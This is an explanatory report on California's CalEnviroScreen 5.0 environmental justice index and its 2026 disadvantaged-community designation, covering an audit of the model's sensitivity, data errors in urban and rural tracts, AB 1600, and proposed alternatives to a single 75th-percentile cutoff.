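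A hypothetical tract ranks at 88 for asthma, 80 for heart disease and 96 for low birth weight, so its health average is 88. Its socioeconomic average is 72, which makes the population half of its score 80. If the state adds cancer, for which the tract ranks at 70, and kidney disease, for which it ranks at 74, the health average falls to 81.6 and the population half to 76.8. This cuts the final score by 4%. The tract is well above the state's midpoint on all five measures, but it could still lose its place to a tract that ranks higher on the new measures than on the old ones.

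The diabetes indicator in version 5.0 dilutes low birth weight in the same way. Its effect on a tract depends on whether the tract ranks higher for diabetes than for the other three conditions.

The choice of data affects designation as much as the choice of disease. CalEnviroScreen measures asthma by emergency room visits. Some immigrants use emergency rooms less than other people, and some have breathing problems other than asthma, which is less common in their home countries. When Huynh and colleagues used survey estimates of COPD instead, the model designated more tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad. Below that level, the two measures gave similar results.

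This is the audit's best evidence of allocative harm, because the error would fall repeatedly on the same group. The outcome of a near tie between two tracts is arbitrary, but it could favor either one. The test changes both the disease and the data source, so it can't show which caused the difference. A survey of diagnosed illness may miss some of the same people, since immigrants are also less likely to see a doctor and get a diagnosis, as LAist's *California spends billions based on this pollution tracker* points out.

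The eighth version in the table, which makes all three changes, on average designated more tracts with many people of colour living in poverty, but the designated tracts contained fewer people of colour overall. Someone who wants the fund to follow poverty might prefer that list, while someone who wants it to follow racial disparities in health and pollution might not, and better data wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

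CalEnviroScreen 1.0 counted the share of nonwhite and Latino residents as an indicator. OEHHA openly dropped it in version 1.1 so that state bodies that may not consider race could use the tool (Liévanos 2018, *Retooling CalEnviroScreen*). Other researchers compared the version 1.1 scores with census data and found that zip codes with more Latino and Black residents still scored higher, whether the researchers added or multiplied the components. The broad racial pattern therefore seems to persist even when a change of formula alters the status of individual tracts.

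Liévanos found in version 2.0 data that the concentration of Latino residents was the strongest demographic predictor of a tract's pollution, even after accounting for traffic, industrial zoning and other factors. Because the index already measures pollution directly, the case for restoring race as an indicator depends on whether discrimination makes the same pollution more harmful, which this analysis didn't test.

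### Tuning the index to favour a party

Huynh and colleagues also tested how far someone inside the agency could manipulate the index to favour a chosen group. They used a computer to search for the version that designated the most tracts, or the fewest, in one political party's state assembly districts. The search could switch between ranks and z-scores, multiply or average, change the health measures, and give each indicator any weight from 0.1 to 0.9. It used the Hooke-Jeeves method, which raises or lowers each weight slightly, keeps any change that helps, and takes smaller steps when no change helps.

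For the party with fewer designated tracts, the search raised the number by up to 39% and cut it by up to 34%. These percentages are large partly because that party starts with few tracts. If it had 400 of 2,000 designated tracts, a 39% increase would add 156. The other party would lose the same 156, about 10% of its 1,600. The researchers ran similar searches to favour White residents and people of colour.

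The test shows that such manipulation is possible, but it is no evidence that anyone at OEHHA has done it. The test also allowed one indicator to count nine times as much as another, while the only explicit weight in the official formula is a half. An official would have to defend such unequal weights at public workshops. A more careful manipulator would choose among the versions in the table, each of which has a respectable justification. The preprint doesn't report how those versions affect each party, which would be a better guide to the practical risk. On the other hand, 39% may not be the true maximum, because a step-by-step search can miss the best answer.

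### OEHHA's defence

When the audit came out in 2024, the agency replied that any change would need "robust scientific evaluation" and an "extensive public process", CalMatters reported. Version 5.0 kept the formula. OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) says that new weights or a new structure were not feasible for that version, and that organisations and communities across the state had helped refine the existing model over many years. The agency plans to revisit the weights when it considers climate indicators for version 6.0.

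Transparency affects OEHHA's choice of data. For diabetes, the agency considered the California Health Interview Survey but used federal estimates instead, because it couldn't publish the survey's raw values and outsiders would have found the scores harder to reproduce. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the same openness made the audit possible.

Stability is also a good reason to keep the formula. An agency that felt free to switch from ranks to z-scores at any update would have the kind of discretion that the manipulation test exploited. Under a fixed formula, officials can argue only over indicators and data, where a bias would be harder to engineer. A fixed formula also spares neighbourhoods further upheaval. Even without a change of formula, 183 tracts, about 2% of the state, moved by more than 30 percentile points between versions 4.0 and 5.0.

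Laura August, who manages the programme, said that the agency took the researchers' criticism seriously. According to LAist, she and other state scientists published a defence in late 2025, concluding that their methods prioritise wide applicability and use "without sacrificing accuracy". That accuracy is hard to assess because there is no independent measure of how disadvantaged a tract is. The formula's openness and stability also don't address the audit's main point, that a public, settled formula can put a tract at 74 when another reasonable one would put it at 80. OEHHA did not state in its 2026 response how many tracts would change under other formulas.

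The State of Oregon has made one of these choices explicit. Its slides present standardisation as a numbered decision, define percentiles and z-scores in plain language, and include a recommendation from a methodology workgroup.

### Are the alternatives equally reasonable?

The 16.1% figure depends on accepting all eight versions as plausible, and OEHHA has grounds to reject some of them. Z-scores can work against OEHHA's aim of finding cumulative burdens, as the tract with one very large plant shows. If only the versions with percentile ranks were used, the share of tracts that could change status would be somewhere between 4.8% and 10.5%. If OEHHA also rejected the extra health data, the share would fall to the 1.4% that comes from averaging the two halves.

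OEHHA has some reason to doubt the federal diabetes estimates it uses. The agency and its community partners reviewed cancer estimates for each tract from the same source and decided that they didn't fully reflect the risks disadvantaged communities face. But OEHHA accepted the diabetes estimates because it found nothing better. It cites studies in which the source's estimates matched direct surveys moderately or strongly for states, counties and towns. Those areas are all larger than most tracts, so the studies are weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate at the tract level, where the index uses them.

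Multiplying z-scores also creates a problem, because a tract that is below average on both halves has two negative scores, and their product is positive. The researchers presumably shifted the scale before multiplying, but the preprint doesn't give the size of the shift. A larger shift makes multiplying behave more like adding, so its size could affect which tracts are on the list.

The tool's developers ran their own sensitivity test in 2012, on 30 zip codes and a preliminary set of indicators. Greenfield and colleagues report that it found low to moderate sensitivity to changes in the formula. This is compatible with the audit, because scores can change very little on average while many tracts near the cutoff change designation.

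Huynh and colleagues think their estimate of 16.1% is too low, because they tried only a few alternatives and had no measure of error in the data. For instance, they didn't test different pollution models or z-scores with a cap on extreme values. The figure is therefore neither an upper limit nor a best estimate, but it does show that a substantial part of the list depends on judgement. How large a part depends on which judgements one accepts.

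### Do high scores go with worse health?

Without a true measure of disadvantage, researchers can check whether the places that score badly also have more illness. Greenfield and colleagues did this for CalEnviroScreen 3.0. For each zip-code area, they counted hospital stays from 2008 to 2011 that involved any of 14 conditions with possible environmental causes, including pneumonia, lung cancer and depression, and divided the total by the population. They excluded CalEnviroScreen's three health indicators because asthma visits would predict asthma admissions. They also accounted for the share of residents over 65 and the tendency of neighbouring areas to resemble each other.

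The main environmental and socioeconomic patterns were both significantly associated with hospital stays, but the socioeconomic one explained more of the variation. Greenfield and colleagues hypothesise that social conditions affect overall disease more than pollution does. Part of the gap may come from measurement. The main socioeconomic pattern captured 66% of the variation in its five indicators, while the two main environmental patterns together captured only 43% in theirs. Pollution is harder to summarise in one number, and a poor summary will predict illness badly even if pollution does great harm.

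The test supports the general idea of the index more than its use for designation. Most of the indicator data came from 2009 to 2016, so the study shows that burdens and illness occur in the same places, but not that a score predicts later illness. Averages for zip codes can't show whether a tract at the 76th percentile is sicker than one at the 74th. Hospital records can miss people who avoid hospitals, which is also a problem for the asthma indicator. Greenfield and colleagues also cite a study that followed patients, in which version 2.0 scores were associated with survival from ovarian cancer.

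Health records couldn't settle which version of the index is best. Greenfield and colleagues' results suggest that if OEHHA chose its weights to predict hospital stays, it would give more weight to poverty and less to pollution. That version might be a good guide for a health department, but it would be an odd way to divide a fund that is supposed to take account of environmental hazards.

Other tools have had even less scrutiny. Daouda and Gould reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and found that few studies used government indices as a main part of their analysis, and that researchers rarely examined how the indices were built. They found no available technical documentation for 5 of the 16 tools they list, including the federal EJScreen, so nobody could rebuild those 5 from public instructions the way Huynh and colleagues rebuilt California's.

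### Checking the data locally

The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) advises developers to involve communities in validation so they can learn which errors are likely and how uncertainty might affect decisions. One Cool Earth (2026), a group on California's central coast, attempted such a check by comparing version 5.0 with administrative records. It reports that local schools' measures of disadvantage are three to six times as high as the census-based indicator, and that 45% of the children at Nipomo Elementary are homeless under the federal definition for schools.

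That definition includes families who share someone else's home because they have lost their own, so the school and census figures partly measure different things. The group's point about survey error is stronger. In the town of Oceano, one of the census inputs has a coefficient of variation of 82%, so its standard error is 82% of the estimate. If the estimate were 10%, the 95% interval would run from zero to about 26%, but CalEnviroScreen would rank the tract as if the figure were exactly 10%.

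Even that interval covers only sampling error. One Cool Earth adds that the census survey misses some seasonal workers and that, because it is conducted in English and Spanish, it misses nearly all of the county's several thousand Indigenous Mexican residents. OEHHA accepts that the survey's unemployment figures shift and that it may undercount undocumented and unhoused people, but says it is the best source available for every tract.

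Huynh and colleagues rebuilt the socioeconomic indicators from census block groups, the smaller areas inside tracts, and 1.9% of tracts changed status. Including this change in the full audit raised the audit's figure from 16.1% to 16.5%. This test doesn't measure how much poverty tracts hide, because the researchers averaged the block groups back into tracts, weighted by population, so the average still hid a poor block group beside a rich one.

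## The 2026 update and the neighbourhoods that lost or missed designation

CalEnviroScreen's formula stayed the same in 2026, but OEHHA updated the data, added two indicators and adopted new census boundaries. About a fifth of the tracts in the top quarter changed as a result. Some neighbourhoods that lost their place had become richer on average. Others moved in the ranking because of a new boundary, or because OEHHA corrected data that also affected other parts of the state.

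### From the January draft to the September list

The draft of version 5.0 came out on 28 January 2026, and OEHHA's *Public Engagement* gives 1 April as the last day for comments. More than 100 local groups signed three letters saying the draft misjudged need in their communities, according to Local News Matters' *Bay Area groups push back on California map that determines disadvantaged communities* (2026). OEHHA then corrected four datasets and published the final version on 1 July. CalEPA announced its proposed list at the same time, took comments until 14 August and issued the final list in September.

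Besides adding indicators for diabetes and small air toxic sites, OEHHA changed some existing ones. The drinking water indicator now covers six more PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The largest hazardous waste facilities now add to the scores of communities up to four kilometres away, up from one, although the outermost ring gets only 5% of a facility's weight. Changes like these can lower a tract's rank just by raising others.

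The new census boundaries also changed which neighbourhoods were designated. A hypothetical tract with a poor half and a comfortable half might have an average score that just reaches the cutoff. If the Census Bureau splits the tract between those halves, the poor half rises in the ranking and the comfortable half loses its designation. The new scores are more accurate in this case, although the residents' circumstances haven't changed.

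OEHHA attributes most of the largest falls to changes in tract boundaries. Of the 183 tracts that moved by more than 30 percentile points, 38 had been above the 75th percentile in version 4.0, so all 38 left the top quarter. They made up less than a tenth of the tracts that left it. Most of the others fell by less, and OEHHA says the causes are hard to pinpoint because data, methods and boundaries all changed at once. For tracts with sharp changes, OEHHA has added a warning to the online map advising users to look at local evidence.

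### Six tracts in Chinatown and the Tenderloin

Six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin neighbourhoods dropped out of the top quarter between the draft and the final version, CalMatters reported in August. Across the Bay Area, 17 tracts did so, according to Brightline Defense's *Comment on the California Environmental Protection Agency's Preliminary 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2026).

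OEHHA made two of the four corrections after complaints about Bayview-Hunters Point, on the other side of the city. It found that the draft had left out some diesel emissions from smaller, scattered sources. In the old shipyard's tract, construction and mining equipment had been the main source of diesel pollution in version 4.0. The draft also left out a large hazardous waste generator in that tract because its address was wrong. OEHHA corrected the fine-particle and cleanup-site data after other comments, but didn't explain in its response what was wrong with them.

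The response also doesn't link any correction to the tracts it moved. Adding missing diesel emissions can't have lowered any tract's raw diesel figure, so that correction could have hurt Chinatown only by lifting other tracts past it. One extra waste generator would affect only the tracts around it. The fine-particle and cleanup corrections could have lowered Chinatown's own figures as well as raising those of other tracts. Someone could test each correction's effect by putting the draft data back into the final index, one indicator at a time, and seeing which tracts return to the top quarter.

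Amy Gilson, a spokesperson for OEHHA, told CalMatters that the corrections made "very minor changes" to indicator scores for some Bay Area tracts. That may well be true, but a small change would have been enough to take the Chinatown tract off the list. A six-point fall in a tract's diesel rank lowers its pollution average by only half a point, but the Chinatown tract, at 74.52, is only about 43 places short of the cutoff out of 9,033 scored tracts.

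State officials also cited newer data. The Bay Area Legislative Caucus (2026) complained of "last minute changes to methodology". Its objection to the timing is fair, because comments on the draft had closed before outsiders could check the corrected scores. But OEHHA couldn't reasonably have left known errors in place, and a neighbourhood that qualified through an error in a draft has a weak claim to keep that advantage. A better argument for Chinatown is that the index has never measured the neighbourhood's main problems.

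### How few Bay Area tracts qualify

Brightline counted the nine-county Bay Area's tracts on the July list, which had the same statewide totals as the final list. Subtracting the Bay Area counts from those totals gives the figures for the rest of California.

| | Bay Area | Rest of California | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracts | 1,764 | 7,342 | 9,106 |
| Top quarter by score | 110 (6.2%) | 2,149 (29.3%) | 2,259 (24.8%) |
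| Designated, including carry-over | 162 (9.2%) | 2,542 (34.6%) | 2,704 (29.7%) |

Score alone qualifies 6.2% of Bay Area tracts and 24.8% of tracts statewide. Carry-over raises those shares to 9.2% and 29.7%.

Carry-over and the small category for unscored, polluted tracts add 47% to the Bay Area's count and 20% to the state's. This suggests that the region lost an unusually large share of its tracts between versions 4.0 and 5.0. The change since version 3.0 is smaller. MTC/ABAG gives 105 Bay Area tracts for the final version 3.0, about 5.3% of the state's top quarter at the time, compared with 4.9% now. The draft of version 3.0 had only 56, so the revisions to that draft helped the region.

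Another 25 Bay Area tracts have lost the label completely. They qualified in 2017 and kept it through carry-over in 2022, but they can't be carried over again. They are in Richmond, Oakland, San Jose, East Palo Alto, San Francisco's South of Market and elsewhere. One Richmond tract contains the Zeneca site, which is contaminated enough to qualify for the federal Superfund cleanup programme. In South of Market, Brightline found a tract that still ranks above the 75th percentile for diesel, traffic, cleanup sites, hazardous waste and overall pollution burden. A tract like that misses the cutoff because the population half of its score is too low.

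The Bay Area's low share doesn't by itself show that the index is biased, because a ranking of need should give a rich region fewer places. Acterra (2026), a Bay Area environmental group, objects that the index doesn't account for high rents. The index does include housing burden as one of its 23 indicators, but that indicator makes up only a tenth of the population half. The poverty indicator also uses a federal income line that is the same in San Francisco as in Fresno, where rents are much lower. The index probably understates hardship in expensive cities, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

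### A lost greening grant

In July 2026 Cyndy Comerford, who manages San Francisco's climate programme, told the San Francisco Public Press that the city's environment department had just lost an urban greening grant, largely because many of the tracts it would have served weren't on the state's list.

This is the applicant's account. Judging how much the label mattered would require the funder's scores, which would show how far the application fell short. The 2026 list was also still a proposal, so the funder had probably used the 2022 list. The loss is therefore better evidence of the label's effect than of the 2026 update's.

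The areas the city wanted to serve are what it calls environmental justice communities, meaning their burdens rank in the top third within San Francisco. Only four of the city's thirteen such communities are on the state's list, according to the San Francisco Environment Department. But a citywide ranking would produce a top third even if no neighbourhood were heavily burdened, so the mismatch doesn't show which list is wrong.

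San Francisco has also received more than $1 billion in climate money since 2015, including more than $786 million for disadvantaged communities, the Public Press reports. CalMatters puts the statewide total for disadvantaged communities at $7.2 billion or more over the same period. If the two figures count the same things, San Francisco got about 11% of this money with 2.6% of the state's tracts. Brightline replies that big transport projects inflate regional totals without bringing much direct benefit to crowded, low-income neighbourhoods.

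Some funders use a different cutoff. A Bay Area Air District grant programme that helped pay for 300 air purifiers gave preference to projects in the top 30% of CalEnviroScreen scores, which would include the Chinatown tract at 74.52.

### Averages in mixed-income tracts

The old shipyard's tract in Hunters Point shows how a neighbourhood's score can fall while its poorest residents stay. The tract's population has doubled since version 4.0 within the same boundary. OEHHA thinks wealthier people moving into new housing probably lowered the tract's population score, and accepts that long-term residents may have seen no improvement.

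If 2,000 of a tract's 4,000 residents have low incomes and 4,000 better-off people move in, the low-income share falls from 50% to 25%, although the same 2,000 people are still poor. If the newcomers are also healthier, asthma visits per resident fall too. The formula multiplies the population half of the score by the pollution half, so a drop in the population half from 80 to 60 cuts the final score by a quarter, even if pollution is unchanged.

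Whether this is an error depends on what the money is for. A programme that gives every household in a tract the same benefit would now spend half its money there on newcomers, so a lower priority makes sense. If the money is for cleaning up a contaminated shipyard, the number of people living beside it matters more than their average income, and that number has doubled.

Comerford wants the index to account for population, because a San Francisco tract may have 11,000 people and a Central Valley one only 1,000. Álvaro Alvarado of OEHHA said his team considered and rejected this because it would push scores towards dense areas and disadvantage rural ones, even where rural pollution was worse. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether spending should reach the most people or the places where conditions are worst.

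### Hazards that the index leaves out

Indoor air is the main omission for San Francisco's single-room-occupancy hotels. The Public Press describes a tenant it calls Ming, who lives with her seven-year-old son in an 80-square-foot room in Chinatown. Doctors blamed the boy's asthma on the building's cockroaches and poor ventilation. They wrote a letter telling the landlord to improve the room, but Ming never delivered it because she feared losing a home that costs $200 a month.

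CalEnviroScreen would count an emergency visit for the boy's asthma, but it has no indicator for mould, pests or ventilation. In a 2021 Brightline survey, 57% of residents of these hotels said they had chronic conditions made worse by bad air from disasters such as wildfires, and only 18% could afford an air filter. The index also leaves out radioactive contamination at the Hunters Point shipyard.

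OEHHA's criteria for a new indicator require data for every tract and a problem that is "a statewide, not just a regional, concern". Indoor air does not currently meet the data requirement. Overcrowding may be a better candidate, and OEHHA plans to examine it along with the risk of displacement.

A new indicator would help some neighbourhoods less than they might hope. If a tract averaged 60 across eight exposure indicators and ranked 99th for indoor air, adding indoor air as a ninth would raise the average to 64.3 and the pollution half of its score by 2.9 points. That might be enough to designate a tract at 74.5 overall, but probably not one at 60. Neighbourhoods with crowded housing in Los Angeles would also gain from the change.

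### Survey error in a small tract

Outside the cities, the problem is often that the Census Bureau's survey reaches too few people. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 and the Accompanying SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* is a letter covering farming communities such as Nipomo, Oceano, San Miguel and Shandon. Krieg wrote it on behalf of One Cool Earth and co-signers including San Luis Obispo County's air pollution district.

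In one Nipomo tract, the survey estimates that 410 people live below the federal poverty line, with a margin of error of 408. The Census Bureau uses a 90% margin, so dividing it by 1.645 gives the standard error:

408 ÷ 1.645 = 248

248 ÷ 410 = 60%

The 90% interval runs from 2 people to 818. If the tract had 4,000 residents, its poverty rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 20%, but CalEnviroScreen would rank it as if the rate were exactly 10.25%.

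Krieg's examples somewhat overstate the error in the index. CalEnviroScreen counts people below twice the federal poverty line, a larger group than those below the line itself, so the relative error is usually smaller. Krieg's highest figure, 82% in Oceano, is for the number of children aged one to four, which isn't one of the 23 indicators.

The effect on a final score is also limited. Poverty makes up a tenth of the population half of the score, so if survey error shifts a tract's poverty rank by 20 points, that half moves by two points. For a tract with a population score of 67, this changes the final score by 3%. An error of that size could change the status of a tract near the cutoff, but the Nipomo tracts rank between the 12th and 29th percentiles overall, too far below the cutoff for it to matter.

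In the letter, Krieg asks OEHHA to flag any socioeconomic figure whose standard error exceeds 30% of the estimate, and to allow other records in its place. This would restore something like the reliability rule that OEHHA dropped in version 5.0. Krieg also asks OEHHA to score large rural tracts by block group, a smaller unit, so that a poor village isn't averaged with the ranches around it. The second request would work against the first, because a smaller area has fewer survey responses and a larger error.

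### What the schools show

Random error can push a tract up or down, but Krieg's more serious claim is that the survey consistently misses poor people. Some farmworkers live in unpermitted housing that isn't on the Census Bureau's address list. Others don't stay long enough to be counted, because the survey counts people only at an address they occupy for at least two months. The survey puts the county's agricultural workforce at 6,767, while a local study that interviewed people in Mixteco and Spanish estimated 9,000 to 15,000.

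As a check, Krieg compares the survey with school records. At Oceano Elementary, 90.7% of pupils are socioeconomically disadvantaged, but only 35.3% of residents in the surrounding tracts have incomes below twice the poverty line. Some gap is expected because children are poorer than adults on average and richer families more often choose private schools. After allowing for both, Krieg would expect 48% to 55% of pupils to be disadvantaged, which leaves a gap of at least 35 points. Krieg calls this a strong indication of a systematic undercount.

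Undercounting alone can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Even with the letter's most generous adjustments, just over 60% of Oceano's residents would need to have low incomes to produce the school's figure. For the survey to show 35% instead, it would have to miss about four in ten residents, all of them with low incomes. Krieg cites undercounts of about 5% for Latino residents nationally and up to a quarter for farmworkers locally.

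Different definitions could account for much of the rest of the gap. Schools also count pupils as disadvantaged if they are homeless, migrant or in foster care, whatever their family's income. Krieg calculates that if all such pupils in Oceano qualified only by those routes, the gap would shrink to less than five points. Krieg reasonably considers this assumption unrealistic because most of these children are poor anyway, but the calculation leaves out pupils who qualify because their parents didn't finish high school. In Nipomo, where the gap is largest, the school draws mainly on the older part of town, while the tracts also contain newer subdivisions, so some of the gap again comes from averaging across different neighbourhoods.

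San Miguel has the strongest case. A gap of 19 to 24 points remains there even under the extreme assumption about homeless, migrant and foster pupils. Its tract ranks at the 92.6th percentile for drinking water contaminants, and about 30% of the 190 private wells that the regional water board tested in the county exceeded a legal limit, compared with about 10% statewide. Krieg estimates that better data would bring San Miguel to about the 75th percentile. The main tracts of the other three towns would reach only the 58th to 70th, so correcting the survey wouldn't get them designated.

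Krieg therefore asked CalEPA for a new category, covering tracts with unreliable survey data and a documented environmental burden. A standard error above 30% would be a bad test of unreliability, because relative error is largest where few people are poor. A rich suburb with an estimated 40 poor residents and a margin of 50 would pass, with a standard error of 76%. The burden test would also be easy to pass, since it would require only a top-tenth rank on any one pollution indicator. Krieg's alternative test, a large gap between survey and school figures, would identify poor places much better. CalEPA's September list has no such category.

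### Farmworkers and Assembly Bill 1600

Assembly Bill 1600, by Assemblymember Arambula, deals with how CalEPA treats farmworker communities when it identifies disadvantaged communities. The Assembly passed it by 60 votes to 10 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1600* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1600* (2026) records that the Governor signed it and that it became Chapter 529 of the 2026 statutes on 27 September.

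The March version of AB 1600, analysed in California State Assembly's *AB 1600* (2026), let CalEPA add farmworker communities in areas with many agricultural workers, particularly seasonal or migrant workers, if residents were disproportionately exposed to pollution from farming or industry. It also required CalEPA to revise its screening tools so that such communities would count as disadvantaged. The enacted version requires the agency to take specified steps on farmworker communities, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1600* (2026).

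Supporters argued that places with many farmworkers in Monterey, Napa, Sonoma and Mendocino counties score too low to qualify. Several of these counties have expensive homes and vineyards, so averaging may partly explain the low scores, as it does in San Francisco. Farm towns in the Central Valley can already score very high, as Parlier does.

Supporters said the bill would open up a state programme that insulates homes and installs solar panels for farmworkers. That benefit is doubtful because, according to the Assembly's analysis, the programme selects households by income and doesn't use CalEnviroScreen. It serves 18 counties, and a new designation wouldn't add Mendocino to them.

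To carry out the law, OEHHA also needs data on where farmworkers live, and the census survey counts them badly. OEHHA expected to spend $300,000 on contractors and $205,000 a year on staff to find suitable data and update the index, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1600* (2026). CARB estimated its own costs at $779,000 a year. The committee warned in April that OEHHA might have to redo the version 5.0 update. OEHHA finished that update before the bill became law. The September list has no farmworker category, so any new designations will have to come later.

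Which places lose out will depend on how CalEPA applies the law. A separate category would add places to the list without removing any, but more places would compete for the same money. If OEHHA instead adds a farmworker indicator to the index, each tract that enters the top quarter will displace another.

### The places that hold the other designations

If the Bay Area had the same share of high-scoring tracts as the state, about 440 of its tracts would be in the top quarter instead of 110. With a fixed number of places, about 330 tracts elsewhere would drop out. Restoring only the 17 tracts that fell out after the draft would displace 17 others.

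CalEPA's July document gives no regional breakdown of the tracts that joined the top quarter. About 450 of the 2,259 tracts in the top quarter are new, and the Bay Area has only 110 of the total, so at least 340 of the new tracts are elsewhere in California. CalMatters names southeast Los Angeles and parts of Long Beach among the dense urban areas that remained in the top quarter, which shows that the index doesn't exclude cities in general.

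Communities in the San Joaquin and eastern Coachella valleys also have claims to designation. In its *Comments on CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Updates* (2026), Leadership Counsel for Justice & Accountability, which works with low-income communities there, calls the index a valuable tool for finding the places with the most severe pollution. The California Environmental Justice Alliance (2026), which works across the state, wanted more information before recommending further categories.

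Brightline objects to setting regions against each other in a zero-sum contest for designation. CalEPA could avoid the competition for places by making the list longer, but the communities on it would still compete for the same fund. A Chinatown tenant with mould on the walls and a family in San Miguel with arsenic in the well both have a good case for being on the list. The people in the 76th-percentile tract that either community would replace might have a good case too, but they had no reason to write to CalEPA in August.

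## Alternatives to a single cutoff

California's cutoff gives a tract at the 74th percentile the same status as one at the 5th. Researchers, campaigners and local governments have proposed several ways to soften the cutoff. Most either lengthen the list, which spreads the fund across more places, or make the rules harder to administer. In its final designation in September 2026, CalEPA adopted none of the proposals it had received in August.

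### Letting more than one model choose

An agency can run several versions of an index and designate every tract that scores above the cutoff in at least one of them. California already does a limited form of this through its carry-over rule, under which it accepts tracts designated using the previous version of CalEnviroScreen.

Huynh and colleagues found that designating tracts that qualify under either version 3.0 or version 4.0 reduced the list's sensitivity to modelling choices by 40.7%. Adding a third model, their own alternative with z-scores, averaging and more health measures, increased the reduction to 71.0%. In their audit, 16.1% of tracts could change status. If these reductions apply to that share, it would fall to about 9.5% with two models and 4.7% with three.

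The third model would lengthen the list by about 10%, or roughly 230 tracts. By itself it would have added about 400 tracts to the official top quarter, so carry-over had probably already covered about 170 of them. Huynh and colleagues also expect less competition between groups. A tract with a large Black population could keep its place through the official version while an immigrant neighbourhood gained one through the alternative.

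Some of the improvement comes from having a longer list. A fairer test would compare the three-model list with a single index with a cutoff low enough to designate the same number of tracts, but the preprint doesn't report this comparison.

Designating every tract that any model selects also favours tracts whose ranks vary between models. A tract that three models rank at 74, 68 and 80 qualifies because of the 80, while a tract that all three rank at 74 does not, although both average 74. An agency could instead use the average rank, a simple kind of ensemble. This would treat the two tracts alike and keep the list at a fixed length, but the agency would still need a cutoff.

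Someone also has to choose the models, and because each new model can add places without removing any, every region has a reason to propose one that suits it. Limiting the choice to past official versions avoids this problem, and two of the August letters asked for version 3.0 to count as well as 4.0. Brightline Defense's *Preliminary 2026 Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation* (2026) argues that counting both would protect long projects such as toxic site cleanups. San Mateo County (2026), south of San Francisco, wants tracts to lose the label only after a "demonstrated, sustained improvement" in conditions.

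An older version of the index still has the old tract boundaries, which makes it a useful safeguard when redrawn boundaries lower a community's score, as the county's examples show. In San Bruno, the Census Bureau split a designated tract in two, and both new tracts scored lower than the old one, although the population hardly changed. In East Palo Alto, a new boundary separated the burdens of a highway, an industrial area and a low-lying shore, so neither new tract's score included all of them.

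According to Brightline, state officials have resisted using version 3.0 because its data is old. A further problem with San Mateo County's test is that the state would have to check the raw figures for pollution, health and income, because a tract can fall in the ranking without improving.

### Tiers and sliding scales

Huynh and colleagues also suggest tiered funding, in which a tract's priority depends on how high it scores. A grant programme could give ten extra points to applicants from tracts above the 80th percentile and five to those between the 70th and 80th. This creates two cutoffs instead of one, but crossing either adds only five points.

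A sliding scale increases the bonus gradually. For example, the bonus could rise by half a point per percentile, from zero at the 65th percentile to ten points at the 85th. The Chinatown tract at 74.52 would then get 4.76 points, and a tract at exactly 75 would get 5. If the ten points depended on designation alone, the Chinatown tract would get none and the other tract would get all ten. With the sliding scale, an error of one percentile in a tract's rank would change its bonus by at most half a point.

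A scale like this suits competitive grants, where agencies already add up points, but not programs that offer free solar panels, where a household either qualifies or doesn't. The 25% minimum also depends on a yes-or-no list to determine which dollars count towards it. The legislature could count a dollar spent in a lower tier as 50 cents, but that would probably need a new law and would make the spending figures harder to follow.

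Researchers would lose something too, because a smooth scale would leave no jump in funding from which to estimate the label's effect.

### Lotteries weighted by score and uncertainty

A lottery would make evaluation easier. Huynh and colleagues mention lotteries weighted by scores and uncertainty but don't design one. In the simplest design, a tract's chance of designation would equal the share of the eight index versions in their audit that select it. A tract selected by six versions, for example, would have a 75% chance.

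Every version selects the same number of tracts, so the tracts' chances add up to that number and the expected length of the list stays the same. The state could draw separately for each tract, or it could draw one of the eight versions at random and adopt its whole list. Separate draws would probably be fairer, because drawing a whole version would make all the tracts that do well with z-scores win or lose together.

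The evidence can't separate the tracts near the cutoff, so those to be designated could be chosen by lottery. The lottery would also create an experiment. If 100 tracts each have a 50% chance of designation, the winners and losers should be alike on average, and any later difference in funding or health would be due to the designation or to chance. The comparison would also cover tracts further from the cutoff than a regression discontinuity can.

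But the eight versions aren't independent, and selection by six of them doesn't mean a tract has a 75% chance of being truly disadvantaged. Whoever chose the versions would set the odds. Residents might also find it harder to accept losing a grant through a draw than through a score they can check. Drawing every year would disrupt long projects, so the state would do better to draw only when it updates the index.

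### Adding the neighbours

Another proposal would designate tracts within half a mile of a high-scoring one. Brightline requested this, and the San Francisco Environment Department and three other city departments offered it as one of two options. They argue that pollution crosses tract boundaries, which the Census Bureau draws by population. California law already reserves 5% of the fund for low-income communities and households in this zone, but the proposal would designate whole tracts as disadvantaged, regardless of their residents' incomes.

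A half-mile buffer would bring in comfortable neighbourhoods near poor ones. Brightline says it would cover all or part of hundreds of Bay Area tracts, while only 162 are now designated in the region. Neither letter gives a statewide figure, though 95% of the top-quarter tracts are outside the Bay Area. The outer limit of the 5% zone would also move out by half a mile, because the law measures the zone from the edge of the disadvantaged communities.

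Chicago has a more selective rule. According to Daouda and Gould, a tract there qualifies if it scores at least 75, or if it scores at least 70 and borders a tract that scores at least 75. This takes account of nearby pollution without admitting low-scoring neighbours. A tract that scores 74 still doesn't qualify if no bordering tract reaches 75.

### Widening the cutoff

The San Francisco departments' other option was to designate the top 35% of tracts, which Brightline and the region's legislators also wanted. San Mateo County asked for the top 40%. A 35% cutoff would cover about 3,160 tracts, roughly 900 more than the top quarter. Brightline calculates that the Bay Area's total would rise from 110 to 241, which would give the region 131 of the added tracts, or about one in seven.

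San Mateo County argues that a lower cutoff would make small changes in scores matter less. This is true for tracts now near the 75th percentile, but about 90 tracts fall within each percentile point, so a cutoff at the 65th would have just as many near misses. The better argument for a lower cutoff is that mistakenly leaving out a tract would be less serious, because the tracts just below the cutoff would generally be less burdened.

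Brightline proposed designating the top quarter of tracts on population characteristics alone. Another option was to designate the top 10% within each region. If the nine-county Bay Area counted as one region, its top 10% would be about 176 tracts. The California Environmental Justice Alliance was asked about several options, including the regional and 35% ones, but says it saw no data or modelling for most of them. It asked CalEPA to publish its analysis and hold further public reviews before changing the categories.

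### How much a longer list dilutes the money

CalEPA mainly objects that a longer list would spread the money too thinly. If a fund has $1 billion to spend in a year, the 25% minimum for disadvantaged communities is $250 million. The table divides that amount equally among the tracts on each list.

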